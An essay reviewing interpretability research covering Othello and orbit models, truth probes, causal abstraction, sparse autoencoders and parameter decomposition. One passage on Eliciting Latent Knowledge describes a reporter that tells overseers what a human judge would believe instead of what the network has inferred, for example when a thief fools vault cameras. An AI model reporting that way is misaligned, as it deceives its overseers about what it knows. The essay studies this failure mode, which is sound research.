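The board does not explain everything the network does. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the usual account, in which the network first updates its board and then uses it to find the legal moves. But Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the correct moves often appear in an earlier layer than the correct board. Late in a game most empty squares are legal, so a simpler rule may be enough. The principle would lead an investigator to expect such a rule, but the network kept using the board as well. When Nanda and colleagues altered the board late in the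 game, the predictions still changed to match, with 0.11 errors instead of 1.99.

The network also represents which discs the latest move flipped, although it could choose a legal next move from the current board alone. This representation affects its predictions too. An investigator who assumed that the network had only the adequate content with the shortest encoding would have missed both the second method and the record of flipped discs.

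### Decoding a property does not show that the network uses it

Hazineh and colleagues trained smaller Othello networks, some with a single layer. Even the smallest chose legal moves about 95% of the time, and a linear probe could read the board from one layer about as well as from the first layer of the full-sized network, where accuracy was 91%. But unlike a four-layer network, a one-layer network did not appear to use its representation of the board. When the researchers changed that representation, the network's predictions did not change to match.

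The same thing happened within the eight-layer network. Probes were most accurate in its last layers, at 99.5%, yet changing the board representation in the last two had no effect on the chosen move. Interventions worked mainly in the middle layers. The network has probably already computed its move by the end, leaving the board representation unused. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total, so old information remains unless something removes it.

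Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give three conditions for a representation: it carries information about a property, the system uses that information in the task, and it can misrepresent the property. A successful probe establishes only the first. The one-layer network's encoding of the board seems to fail the second. Intervening on the middle layers of the larger network provides evidence for the second and third, because the network then treats a disc as "mine" when the game so far makes it "yours", and chooses its move accordingly.

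### Force, ellipse or shortcut?

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on simulated orbits from ten million solar systems. The network predicted planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error. Vafa and colleagues asked whether it had also learned Newtonian mechanics, in which the force between a planet and its sun is

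F = Gm₁m₂ ÷ r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The alternative was that it had learned shortcuts that work only for particular tasks.

The simulated planets do not pull on one another, so each follows a fixed ellipse, and the network could predict a planet's next position by continuing its ellipse. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so the smallest adequate encoding would leave it out and would therefore lack the information needed to calculate the force on the planet. An investigator who measured encoding cost by the length of a physical theory would instead start with force, because Newton's law is a short formula that covers every orbit.

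Vafa and colleagues tested the network with an "inductive bias probe", which trains the network further on many small new datasets and examines how it generalises from each. Unlike a conventional probe, it does not read the network's activations. In every dataset, the right answer depends only on the state of the world. A network that has learned to use those states should give the same answer for two inputs that lead to the same state, and often different answers for inputs that lead to different states.

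A simple version uses a walker on a line with five positions, starting at position 1. "Right" and "right, right, left" both end at position 2, so the network should treat them alike, while "right, right" ends at position 3. On scales where 0 means no better than an uninformative model and 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.48 for treating sequences that end at the same position alike and 0.68 for distinguishing sequences that end at different positions. An LSTM, an older type of network that reads one step at a time, scored 0.78 and 0.92. Both networks always predicted legal steps. The LSTM may do better because it has to carry all its information about the walk forward in a limited memory, whereas a transformer has access to every earlier step.

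For orbits, Vafa and colleagues made 100 datasets of 100 examples each. The network often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in similar ones. They also trained it to predict the force on each planet in our solar system from 1% of the true values, and its predictions were poor. They then used a program that searches for formulas to describe the network's force predictions in five samples of solar systems. The program found five different laws, none of them Newton's. One was the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of one mass and did not include distance. A comparison model given the true state recovered Newton's law every time.

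This is good evidence that the network had no ready-made representation of force, but weaker evidence about what it had instead, because a formula fitted to bad predictions may change from sample to sample even if a single mechanism produced them all. The missing planetary masses don't fully explain the failure. In the solar-system test, the researchers rescaled the forces for each planet, which removed the effect of its mass. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the motion, and still recovered a wrong law.

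### How much of the past the network can see

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to the form of the input. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own symbol. At the start of training, the network's encodings of neighbouring positions were no more alike than those of distant ones. Even after training, a linear probe could recover positions from these encodings with an R² of only about 0.86. Without accurate positions, the network could not calculate distance, let alone force.

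Liu and colleagues trained transformers directly on the coordinates, adding random noise so that the networks learned to cope with their own errors. They then varied how many past positions each network received as input.

| Positions visible | R² for force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The physics explains why two positions favour force. For a short time step Δt, a planet's next position is approximately

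r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − GM(Δt)² r(t) ÷ |r(t)|³

where r is now the planet's position relative to the sun and M is the sun's mass. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends it toward the sun. If GM = 1, the planet is at a distance of 1 and the time step is 0.2, the bend is 0.04. A network that sees only two positions has to work out this last term, which is the force per unit of the planet's mass, at every step. With 100 positions, it can estimate the shape of the ellipse from all of them and continue the curve. Noise in individual positions then matters less, and the networks with longer histories did predict more accurately.

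The result supports the claim that encoding cost depends on a system's ecology, which includes its inputs. Neither force nor the ellipse has the lower encoding cost in general. But Liu and colleagues did not estimate these costs. They chose a history of two positions because Newton's law needs only two, and they describe the outcome in terms of the assumptions built into each network. The explanation of why each content has the lower cost in its own setting was again given after the results were known.

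Their evidence also consists entirely of linear decoding. They did not change the "force" in a network to see whether its predicted orbit bent differently. The case that the network uses the force is stronger than the similar case for the one-layer Othello networks, because no network can predict the next position accurately from two others without calculating something equivalent to the last term. It is less clear that the network with a long history uses the ellipse, since it could compute the shape and then rely on something else.

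Vafa and colleagues also tested networks trained on Othello. Their transformer scored 0.70 for treating the same board alike and 0.62 for separating different boards, while one with no Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84. So training on the game had not made the board a better guide to new tasks. The networks tended to confuse different boards with the same legal moves. Another type of network, trained further to output the whole board, often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves.

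We would expect this if the networks kept only the distinctions that mattered for the next move. Vafa and colleagues proposed this coarser content by reasoning from the training task, not from encoding cost. The finding need not conflict with the successful interventions of Nanda and colleagues, because a network can use a representation of the board to predict moves but rely on something else, such as the order of the moves, when it learns a new task from 100 examples.

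### True, commonly believed or likely to be asserted?

Probes can often separate true statements from false ones in a language model's activations, but the direction they find might encode what people commonly believe, or what a text is likely to assert, rather than truth. What a text is likely to assert is the natural first hypothesis for a network trained to predict text, because the task already requires the network to represent it.

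Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, point out that tracking truth could help a model predict text. One label per claim could replace a separate record of what each kind of writer will say about it, much as one state replaced many responses for the animal facing traffic. But the label could instead mean "commonly believed", which would predict texts better where most people are mistaken, because writers assert what they believe.

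Researchers who study this problem have reasoned about cost in advance. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Christiano, Cotra and Xu imagine a network that predicts what the cameras in a vault holding a diamond will show. Engineers use answers from human judges to train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. The reporter could learn to report what the network has inferred about the diamond, or to predict what a judge would say. These two strategies give the same answers whenever the judge is right, but different answers when a thief has fooled the cameras.

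Direct reporting requires translating the network's concepts into human ones. If the concepts are similar, the translation may be short and take fewer resources than a detailed model of human judgement. If the network represents the vault very differently, the translation may be long, while the model of human judgement need not grow. That model may take little extra if the network already models people for other reasons. Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered penalising reporters that are complex or slow, but described situations in which these penalties would still favour the wrong reporter, the one that models the judge.

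Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid human judgements altogether. They turned each question into a pair of statements, one answering yes and one answering no, and trained a probe to give them probabilities p₁ and p₂ that minimise

(p₁ − (1 − p₂))² + min(p₁, p₂)²

The first term requires the probabilities of the two answers to add up to 1, and the second discourages the probe from giving both answers a probability of one half. Truth has this structure because exactly one of the answers is correct.

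Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, proved that many other properties have it too. Take any yes-or-no property of the question, such as whether it contains the word "banana". Let p₁ be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't, and let p₂ be 1 − p₁. Both terms are then zero, so the probe is perfect by this measure while ignoring truth. In their experiments, probes often detected an irrelevant word the researchers had added to the questions, or a fictional character's stated opinion, instead of the correct answer.

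Probes trained on human labels have a related weakness. Levinstein and Herrmann found that such probes could sort statements of one kind well but fail on their negations. A probe for truth should reverse its answer when a statement is negated, so these probes had probably found something that coincided with truth in the training data.

Marks and Tegmark, in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), went beyond decoding and found directions they could use to make a language model treat false statements as true, and true ones as false. They also used statements whose truth did not match their likelihood, which counts against interpreting the directions as "likely to be asserted". But they worked with simple, uncontroversial facts, for which "true" and "commonly believed" agree, and they acknowledged that they could not separate the two. An intervention that uses only such statements cannot separate them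 either. Researchers would need claims that most people get wrong but that the model gets right, as shown by evidence that does not depend on the probe.

### When does an intervention establish content?

An intervention tests a hypothesis about content only if the researcher specifies which part of the network carries the content and what should happen when that part changes. Geiger and colleagues make this requirement precise with the theory of causal abstraction, which compares a network with a simpler model of how it might work.

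In their example task, someone sees two pairs of pictures and has to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or neither does. One way to solve it is to work out whether the first pair matches (B₁), whether the second matches (B₂), and whether B₁ and B₂ are equal. Suppose a network is given two identical diamonds, then a smiling face and a frowning one. The first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the right answer is no. The researcher then runs the network on other pictures in which the second pair does match, and copies the activations that supposedly carry B₂ into the first run. If the hypothesis is right, the answer should change to yes.

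Geiger and colleagues call this an interchange intervention. Wijmans and colleagues did something similar when they copied one blind agent's memory into another. Because the network produces each copied value by itself, the intervention is less likely to put the network into an artificial state, although the combination of values may still be new.

The formal condition is

τ(Run(L with i)) = Run(H with ω(i))

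Here L is the network, H is the simpler model, i is an intervention on the network and ω(i) is the corresponding intervention on the model. The mapping τ translates the network's activations into the model's variables. For every intervention in a chosen set, intervening on the network and then translating the activations must give the same result as translating the intervention and then running the model.

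Geiger and colleagues report that earlier researchers found the two-step method in a trained network, but only after rotating the activation space so that B₁ and B₂ each corresponded to a combination of units rather than to whole units. The "mine" and "yours" directions in Othello are also combinations of units.

The difficulty is deciding how complicated a translation may be. Suppose a circuit works out B₁ but computes the final answer directly from all four pictures, without first checking whether the second pair matches. A researcher can still recover B₂, because the second pair matches exactly when B₁ and the final answer are equal. With a suitable translation, and interventions that replace several parts of the circuit at once, the circuit satisfies the formal condition for the two-step method, even though it seems wrong to say that it used that method.

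This is a general problem. According to Geiger and colleagues, Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that if any reversible translation is allowed, every network that performs a task implements every algorithm for it, under fairly weak assumptions. A successful intervention would then not be evidence for one algorithm over another. The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle made a similar objection earlier, arguing that under loose enough rules almost any physical system carries out almost any computation.

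Most researchers respond by allowing only linear translations, such as rotations. This restriction has some support, because a complicated code would take extra computation to use. Each layer of a network begins by taking weighted sums, so a later layer can read a linear direction in one step. But the restriction can exclude real representations. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks that store a sequence by giving each position a different order of magnitude, which no linear translation captures.

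Geiger and colleagues argue that these questions are best studied together with generalisation and prediction. A researcher could fit a translation on one set of inputs, then use it to predict the effects of interventions on inputs of a different kind. A translation flexible enough to fit any algorithm can match the first set whatever the network is doing, so that match is weak evidence about what the network represents. If the translation also predicts the effects on the second set, the researcher has better reason to think that the content comes from the network rather than from the translation.

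## Do tools that search for short descriptions find what a network represents?

Researchers found the board inside the Othello network because they knew what to look for. With a language model they usually don't, so they use tools that divide its activations or weights into parts automatically. Many divisions fit equally well, and most of these tools favour one that gives a short description. This resembles representational minimalism, but that principle concerns encoding cost, the resources the network uses for a representation, while description length is the number of bits an analyst needs to write the representation down.

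The trained skull network shows how far a short description can differ from what a network represents. An analyst could describe this network briefly as "draw the left half, then mirror it". That description would reproduce the picture almost exactly, but it would be wrong about the network, which draws the two sides with separate mechanisms.

A short description of a network is evidence of what the network represents only if something links the description's length to how much the network itself must store or compute. Training might create this link by making the network economical in the same respect, as when weight decay leads it to replace memorised sums with a general rule. The analyst's coding scheme might also create it by using the network's own operations as primitives, so that whatever is short to describe also takes the network little computation. Without such a link, the description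 may be a good summary of a network that works in some other way.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites another network's activations as a combination of a few features. It takes the list of numbers a that one layer produces for one token (a word or part of a word) and computes

f = ReLU(W₁a + b₁)

â = W₂f + b₂

The list f is much longer than a, but most of its entries are zero. Each entry is the strength of one candidate feature, and the matching column of W₂ is that feature's direction in activation space. The reconstruction â adds up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its strength, plus a constant. Together the directions form a dictionary. Training typically minimises

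‖a − â‖² + λ × (sum of the strengths in f)

The first term penalises errors, the second penalises the use of features, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers then read the texts that activate each feature and try to name it.

The penalty is necessary because a dictionary with more directions than the layer has dimensions can produce the same activations in infinitely many ways. Preferring few active features makes sense if the network itself packs many rarely active features into overlapping directions.

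Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, object that counting active features goes wrong at the extreme. A dictionary could have one entry for every activation in the data. A single active feature would then always be enough, but the dictionary would only be a list of examples. They instead count the bits needed to send the activations to someone else, which come to at most about

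L₀ × (B + log₂ D)

per token. L₀ is the number of active features, B is the number of bits for each strength, and log₂ D is the number of bits needed to say which of the D features in the dictionary is active. For one layer of GPT-2, with 7 bits for each strength, the formula gives these totals.

| Code | Numbers sent per token | Dictionary size | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 768 | none | 5,376 |
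| Sparse autoencoder | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 |
| One entry per activation | 1 | 50,257¹²⁸ | 2,006 |

Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for the last code, apparently because they multiplied B by log₂ D instead of adding them. The autoencoder has the shortest code either way, but it has the advantage of being allowed errors, and it reproduces only 93% of the variation in the activations. The totals also leave out the dictionary, whose 25,000 directions take about 154 million bits at 8 bits per number. The autoencoder therefore saves bits overall only after about 39,000 tokens.

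Ayonrinde and colleagues keep the penalty during training and apply description length afterwards. They train several autoencoders with different dictionary sizes and numbers of active features, then choose the one with the shortest description among those that are equally accurate. For handwritten digits, the chosen autoencoder had a dictionary of intermediate size, and its features looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. Small dictionaries gave dots and fragments, and large ones gave nearly whole digits copied from the data.

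Strokes are a sensible way to divide up digits, but the autoencoders worked on the images themselves, so this result doesn't test whether they can find what another network represents. In GPT-2, the layer produces 768 numbers per token whichever dictionary the analyst uses, and the network uses no bits to name features, so the best dictionary size is a property of the analyst's encoding scheme.

Which dictionary gives the shortest description also depends partly on the analyst's data. Suppose that features A and B are each active on 10% of tokens. An autoencoder can represent "A and B" by activating both features, or it can activate a third feature instead. The third feature always lowers the average number of active features. If A and B are independent, it lengthens the description slightly, from 0.94 to 0.95 bits per token. If they occur together on 8% of tokens, it shortens the description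 to 0.69 bits. An analyst who switched from newspapers to cookery books might therefore prefer a different dictionary for the same network.

### When a general feature falls silent

Sparsity can also hide a feature that the network uses. Suppose a language model represents "short" by adding a direction g, for "starts with S", to a direction s, for the word itself, so that its activation is g + s. An autoencoder whose dictionary contains g and s has to activate both features to reproduce this. One whose dictionary contains g and g + s can reproduce it just as exactly by activating only the g + s feature. If every direction has length 1 and g and s are at right angles, the feature strengths add up to 2 with the first dictionary and about 1.41 with the second. Training therefore favours the second dictionary, in which the "starts with S" feature does not activate for "short".

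Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, call this "feature absorption". They first produced it with four directions they had chosen, so they knew what the autoencoder should find. One direction was active in 25% of cases and each of the others in 5%. The autoencoder recovered all four when they were independent. But when the second could be active only if the first was, the autoencoder's unit for the first was inactive whenever the second was active. Chanin and colleagues also proved that absorption lowers the training loss in this setting.

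They found the same thing in the language model Gemma-2-2B. One autoencoder feature seemed to detect words that start with S, but it did not activate on "short", where a feature for that particular word activated instead. Setting the "short" feature to zero reduced the model's tendency to name the right first letter far more than removing any other feature did. But once the researchers had taken the "starts with S" direction out of the "short" feature, setting it to zero no longer had a significant effect. The model had represented and used the general property, but the autoencoder's features did not show this. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds that others had released. Changing the size or sparsity did not eliminate it.

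Absorption shortens the analyst's list of active features but saves the network nothing, since the network produces g + s in either case. Switching from sparsity to description length does not automatically help. If one feature is active in 25% of cases and another in 5%, and the second implies the first, the number of bits needed to specify which are active depends on the code.

| Dictionary and code | Average active features | Bits |
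|---|---|---|
| General and specific, coded separately | 0.30 | 1.10 |
| General silent when specific is active | 0.25 | 1.01 |
| General first, specific only if general is active | 0.30 | 0.99 |

Description length also favours absorption if the code treats the features as unrelated. The last code avoids this by a small margin, because it mentions the specific feature only when the general one is active. Ayonrinde and colleagues proposed tree-structured dictionaries of this kind, with "animal" above "bird", but did not train one. This fix also requires the analyst to choose a code that suits hierarchies before looking at the network, much as ranking two programs by length depends on the programming language.

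Splitting a feature is not always a mistake. Chanin and colleagues found an autoencoder with one feature for words starting with a capital L and another for words starting with a small l, which an analyst can easily recognise and combine. Absorption is worse because the general feature looks complete but has exceptions that nobody would think to check.

### Decomposing the weights

An autoencoder describes activations, so its features need not match anything that the weights compute. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, proposed dividing up the weights instead. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, writes all the network's weights as a sum of components and trains the components to meet three aims:

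- Faithfulness: the components add up to the original weights.
- Minimality: the network needs as few components as possible for any one input.
- Simplicity: each component involves few layers and has a low rank in each. A matrix of rank one, the simplest kind, reads a single direction and writes to a single direction.

For each input, the method estimates how much every component contributes to the output, keeps only the highest-ranking ones, and trains those alone to produce the original output. Braun and colleagues describe this as minimising the description length of the mechanisms the network uses for each input. The first aim ties that description to the network more closely than an autoencoder does, because the analyst has to account for the weights that perform the computation.

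Braun and colleagues tested the method on three small networks. In the network that packs five features into two dimensions, it found one component for each feature. The components pointed in almost exactly the right directions but were about 11% too small. The second network computed 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons, and the method still found a component for each function. When the researchers removed half of the components, the output barely changed if they kept those for the active inputs, and usually changed a lot if they did not. The third network spread similar computations over two layers. The method found components that spanned both layers, though more of them mixed two functions.

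These successes are weaker evidence than they seem, because Braun and colleagues argued for their account of the five-feature network's true mechanisms partly by saying it was faithful, minimal and simple. A method that searches for those properties would find the mechanisms they chose even if the properties were a poor guide to the mechanisms of other networks.

The second network also turned out to be less well understood than the test required. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, which introduced a successor to the method, reports that the researchers had been unsure whether the network's output matrix contained a separate mechanism for each function or a single mechanism for all of them. The original method divided the matrix into about 100 components, while the successor found one component of rank 50. The successor's developers think the original result was wrong because the number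 of components to keep was badly chosen. They may be right, since their version matches the network's computations more closely. But an analyst who had used only the first method would have had a plausible short description and no sign that it might be wrong.

The newer method does not require that number. It divides each matrix into rank-one parts and trains a predictor to estimate how necessary each part is for a given input. It then reduces the parts predicted to be unnecessary by random amounts. If the output changes, the predictor was wrong. In one test, the researchers inserted a matrix that passed two numbers along unchanged. A sparse dictionary could keep adding more specialised features for such a step, but the new method used two parts, as many as the matrix needs. If it had added narrower parts, the sum of the parts would no longer have matched the original weights.

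### Do the results hold in language models?

Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, applied stochastic parameter decomposition to GPT-2-small using only two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant playing basketball and one about Tiger Woods playing golf. They found parts that were active on the athletes' names. Suppressing these parts in the original model made it less likely to name the right sport and left the other examples largely unaffected.

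Christensen and Smith also warn that when a decomposition covers few inputs, most of the network's weights go unused, and training can write a new, smaller circuit into them. The search then finds a shorter description, but of a circuit the original network never had. To discourage this, they replace only some of the layers at a time, so that the new parts have to work with original ones.

The largest test so far is on a language model with 67 million parameters and four layers. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, trained the model and decomposed it with a stricter version of the method. This version removes unnecessary parts by random amounts, as before, but also searches for the combination of removals that does the most damage. This matters because parts can cancel out. If one part adds 2 to an output and another subtracts 2, removing both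 changes nothing, but removing only one changes the output. The stricter method counts both as necessary.

The decomposition used only about 10,000 of the 38,912 rank-one parts available, and needed an average of 205 for each token. When the number available rose eightfold, the number in use, counted slightly differently, stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. By contrast, in transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders but predict a layer's output from its input, the number of features grew almost in proportion to dictionary size. This is good evidence that the decomposition method avoids arbitrary splitting.

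Evidence is mixed on whether the selected parts are the ones the model uses. With every part switched on, the model's prediction loss was 2.72, close to the original 2.71. With only the parts marked as necessary, it was between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on how strictly Bushnaq and colleagues defined "necessary". The original model performed about that well after 8 to 12% of its training. A brief search for damaging ways to remove the parts marked as unnecessary changed the predictions moderately (a divergence of 0.83, where 0 means no change). A search eight times as long raised the divergence to 25. Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that a good decomposition should withstand every possible attack, but these results show that some combinations of the "unnecessary" parts still matter.

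Tests of particular parts are more encouraging. One pair of parts, spread over several attention heads (the units that researchers usually study one at a time), seemed to make the model attend to recent tokens. Removing one member of the pair greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing other parts of the same matrix had little effect. Bushnaq and colleagues also rewrote some parts by hand to change how the model predicts emotions. According to the announcement, as narrated on the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026), the developers consider the approach "more-or-less ready" for models that people care about, but this is a forecast based on a far smaller model.

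### Short parts that are hard to understand

A decomposition can be short and still be useless to a person. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, therefore divide a decomposition's complexity in two. Representation complexity is the number of bits needed to describe the parts and how they connect. Interpretation complexity is the number of bits needed to explain in human terms what the parts do. A new decomposition is better if it reduces representation complexity by at least as much as it increases interpretation complexity.

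Suppose a new decomposition shortens the description of a network from 1,000 bits to 700. If explaining its parts takes 400 bits instead of 200, the total falls from 1,200 to 1,100 and the change is worthwhile. If explaining them takes 600 bits, the total rises to 1,300. Dividing a part further does not always shorten even the description of the network, because smaller parts need more connections.

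Interpretation complexity is hard to measure because it depends on what the reader already knows. Gauderis and colleagues suggest giving shorter codes to the kinds of decomposition that people tend to understand, such as sparse or hierarchical ones. If the code ranks decompositions in exactly the same order as interpretation complexity does, every compression also gives a better explanation. The hope that such compressions exist rests on Ayonrinde and Jaburi's conjecture that people can understand most of the important behaviour of a system that has explanatory knowledge. The proposal is theoretical, and its main argument includes no experiments.

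Both costs in the proposal are costs to the analyst, so it needs a separate requirement that the explanation be true of the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the network's activations in each layer, on a stated range of inputs. "Draw the left half, then mirror it" is behaviourally faithful to the trained skull network but not explanatorily faithful, because symmetry appears only in that network's last layer.

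Gauderis and colleagues set an even stricter requirement, that one could reconstruct what each part computes from its explanation. But when they relax their rules for restructuring a network, they require only that its overall outputs stay close to those of the original. An analyst who relied on that condition alone could replace the network's real mechanism with a neater one.

Matching the activations isn't enough to identify what a network represents, either. A dictionary with g and s reproduces the activation for "short" as well as one with g and g + s, so Ayonrinde and Jaburi's condition cannot distinguish them at that layer. Chanin and colleagues needed an intervention to show that "starts with S" was what mattered.

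### Testing whether shorter is truer

The most useful test cases are networks for which the shortest description of the behaviour is known to be wrong about what the network represents. The two skull networks draw the same picture, but a tool that finds what each one uses should report shared parts for the two sides of the evolved skull and separate parts for the trained one, even though separate parts take more bits to describe. If it reports symmetry throughout for both, it has described the picture rather than how each network produces it.

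Grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and later learns the general rule, offers a similar test within a single network. Even while the network is still memorising, the rule is the shortest description of its correct answers. A tool that tracks what the network represents should still describe memorised pairs at this stage and the rule only later. If researchers then remove most of the training examples and the network goes back to memorising, the tool's description should become longer again.

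Nobody knows a large language model's mechanism in advance, but researchers can compare how well the shortest description and its closest rivals predict the effects of interventions on new kinds of text. For example, if "starts with S" is a single feature that covers "short", removing its direction should make the model worse at naming the first letter of both "short" and "snake". An analyst who read the absorbed dictionary literally would expect the model to get worse only on "snake".

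Repeating such comparisons over many networks and features would show how often the shortest description makes the best predictions. If it did so in eight cases out of ten, an analyst could reasonably start the next case with odds of 4 to 1 in its favour, at least for a network of the same kind.
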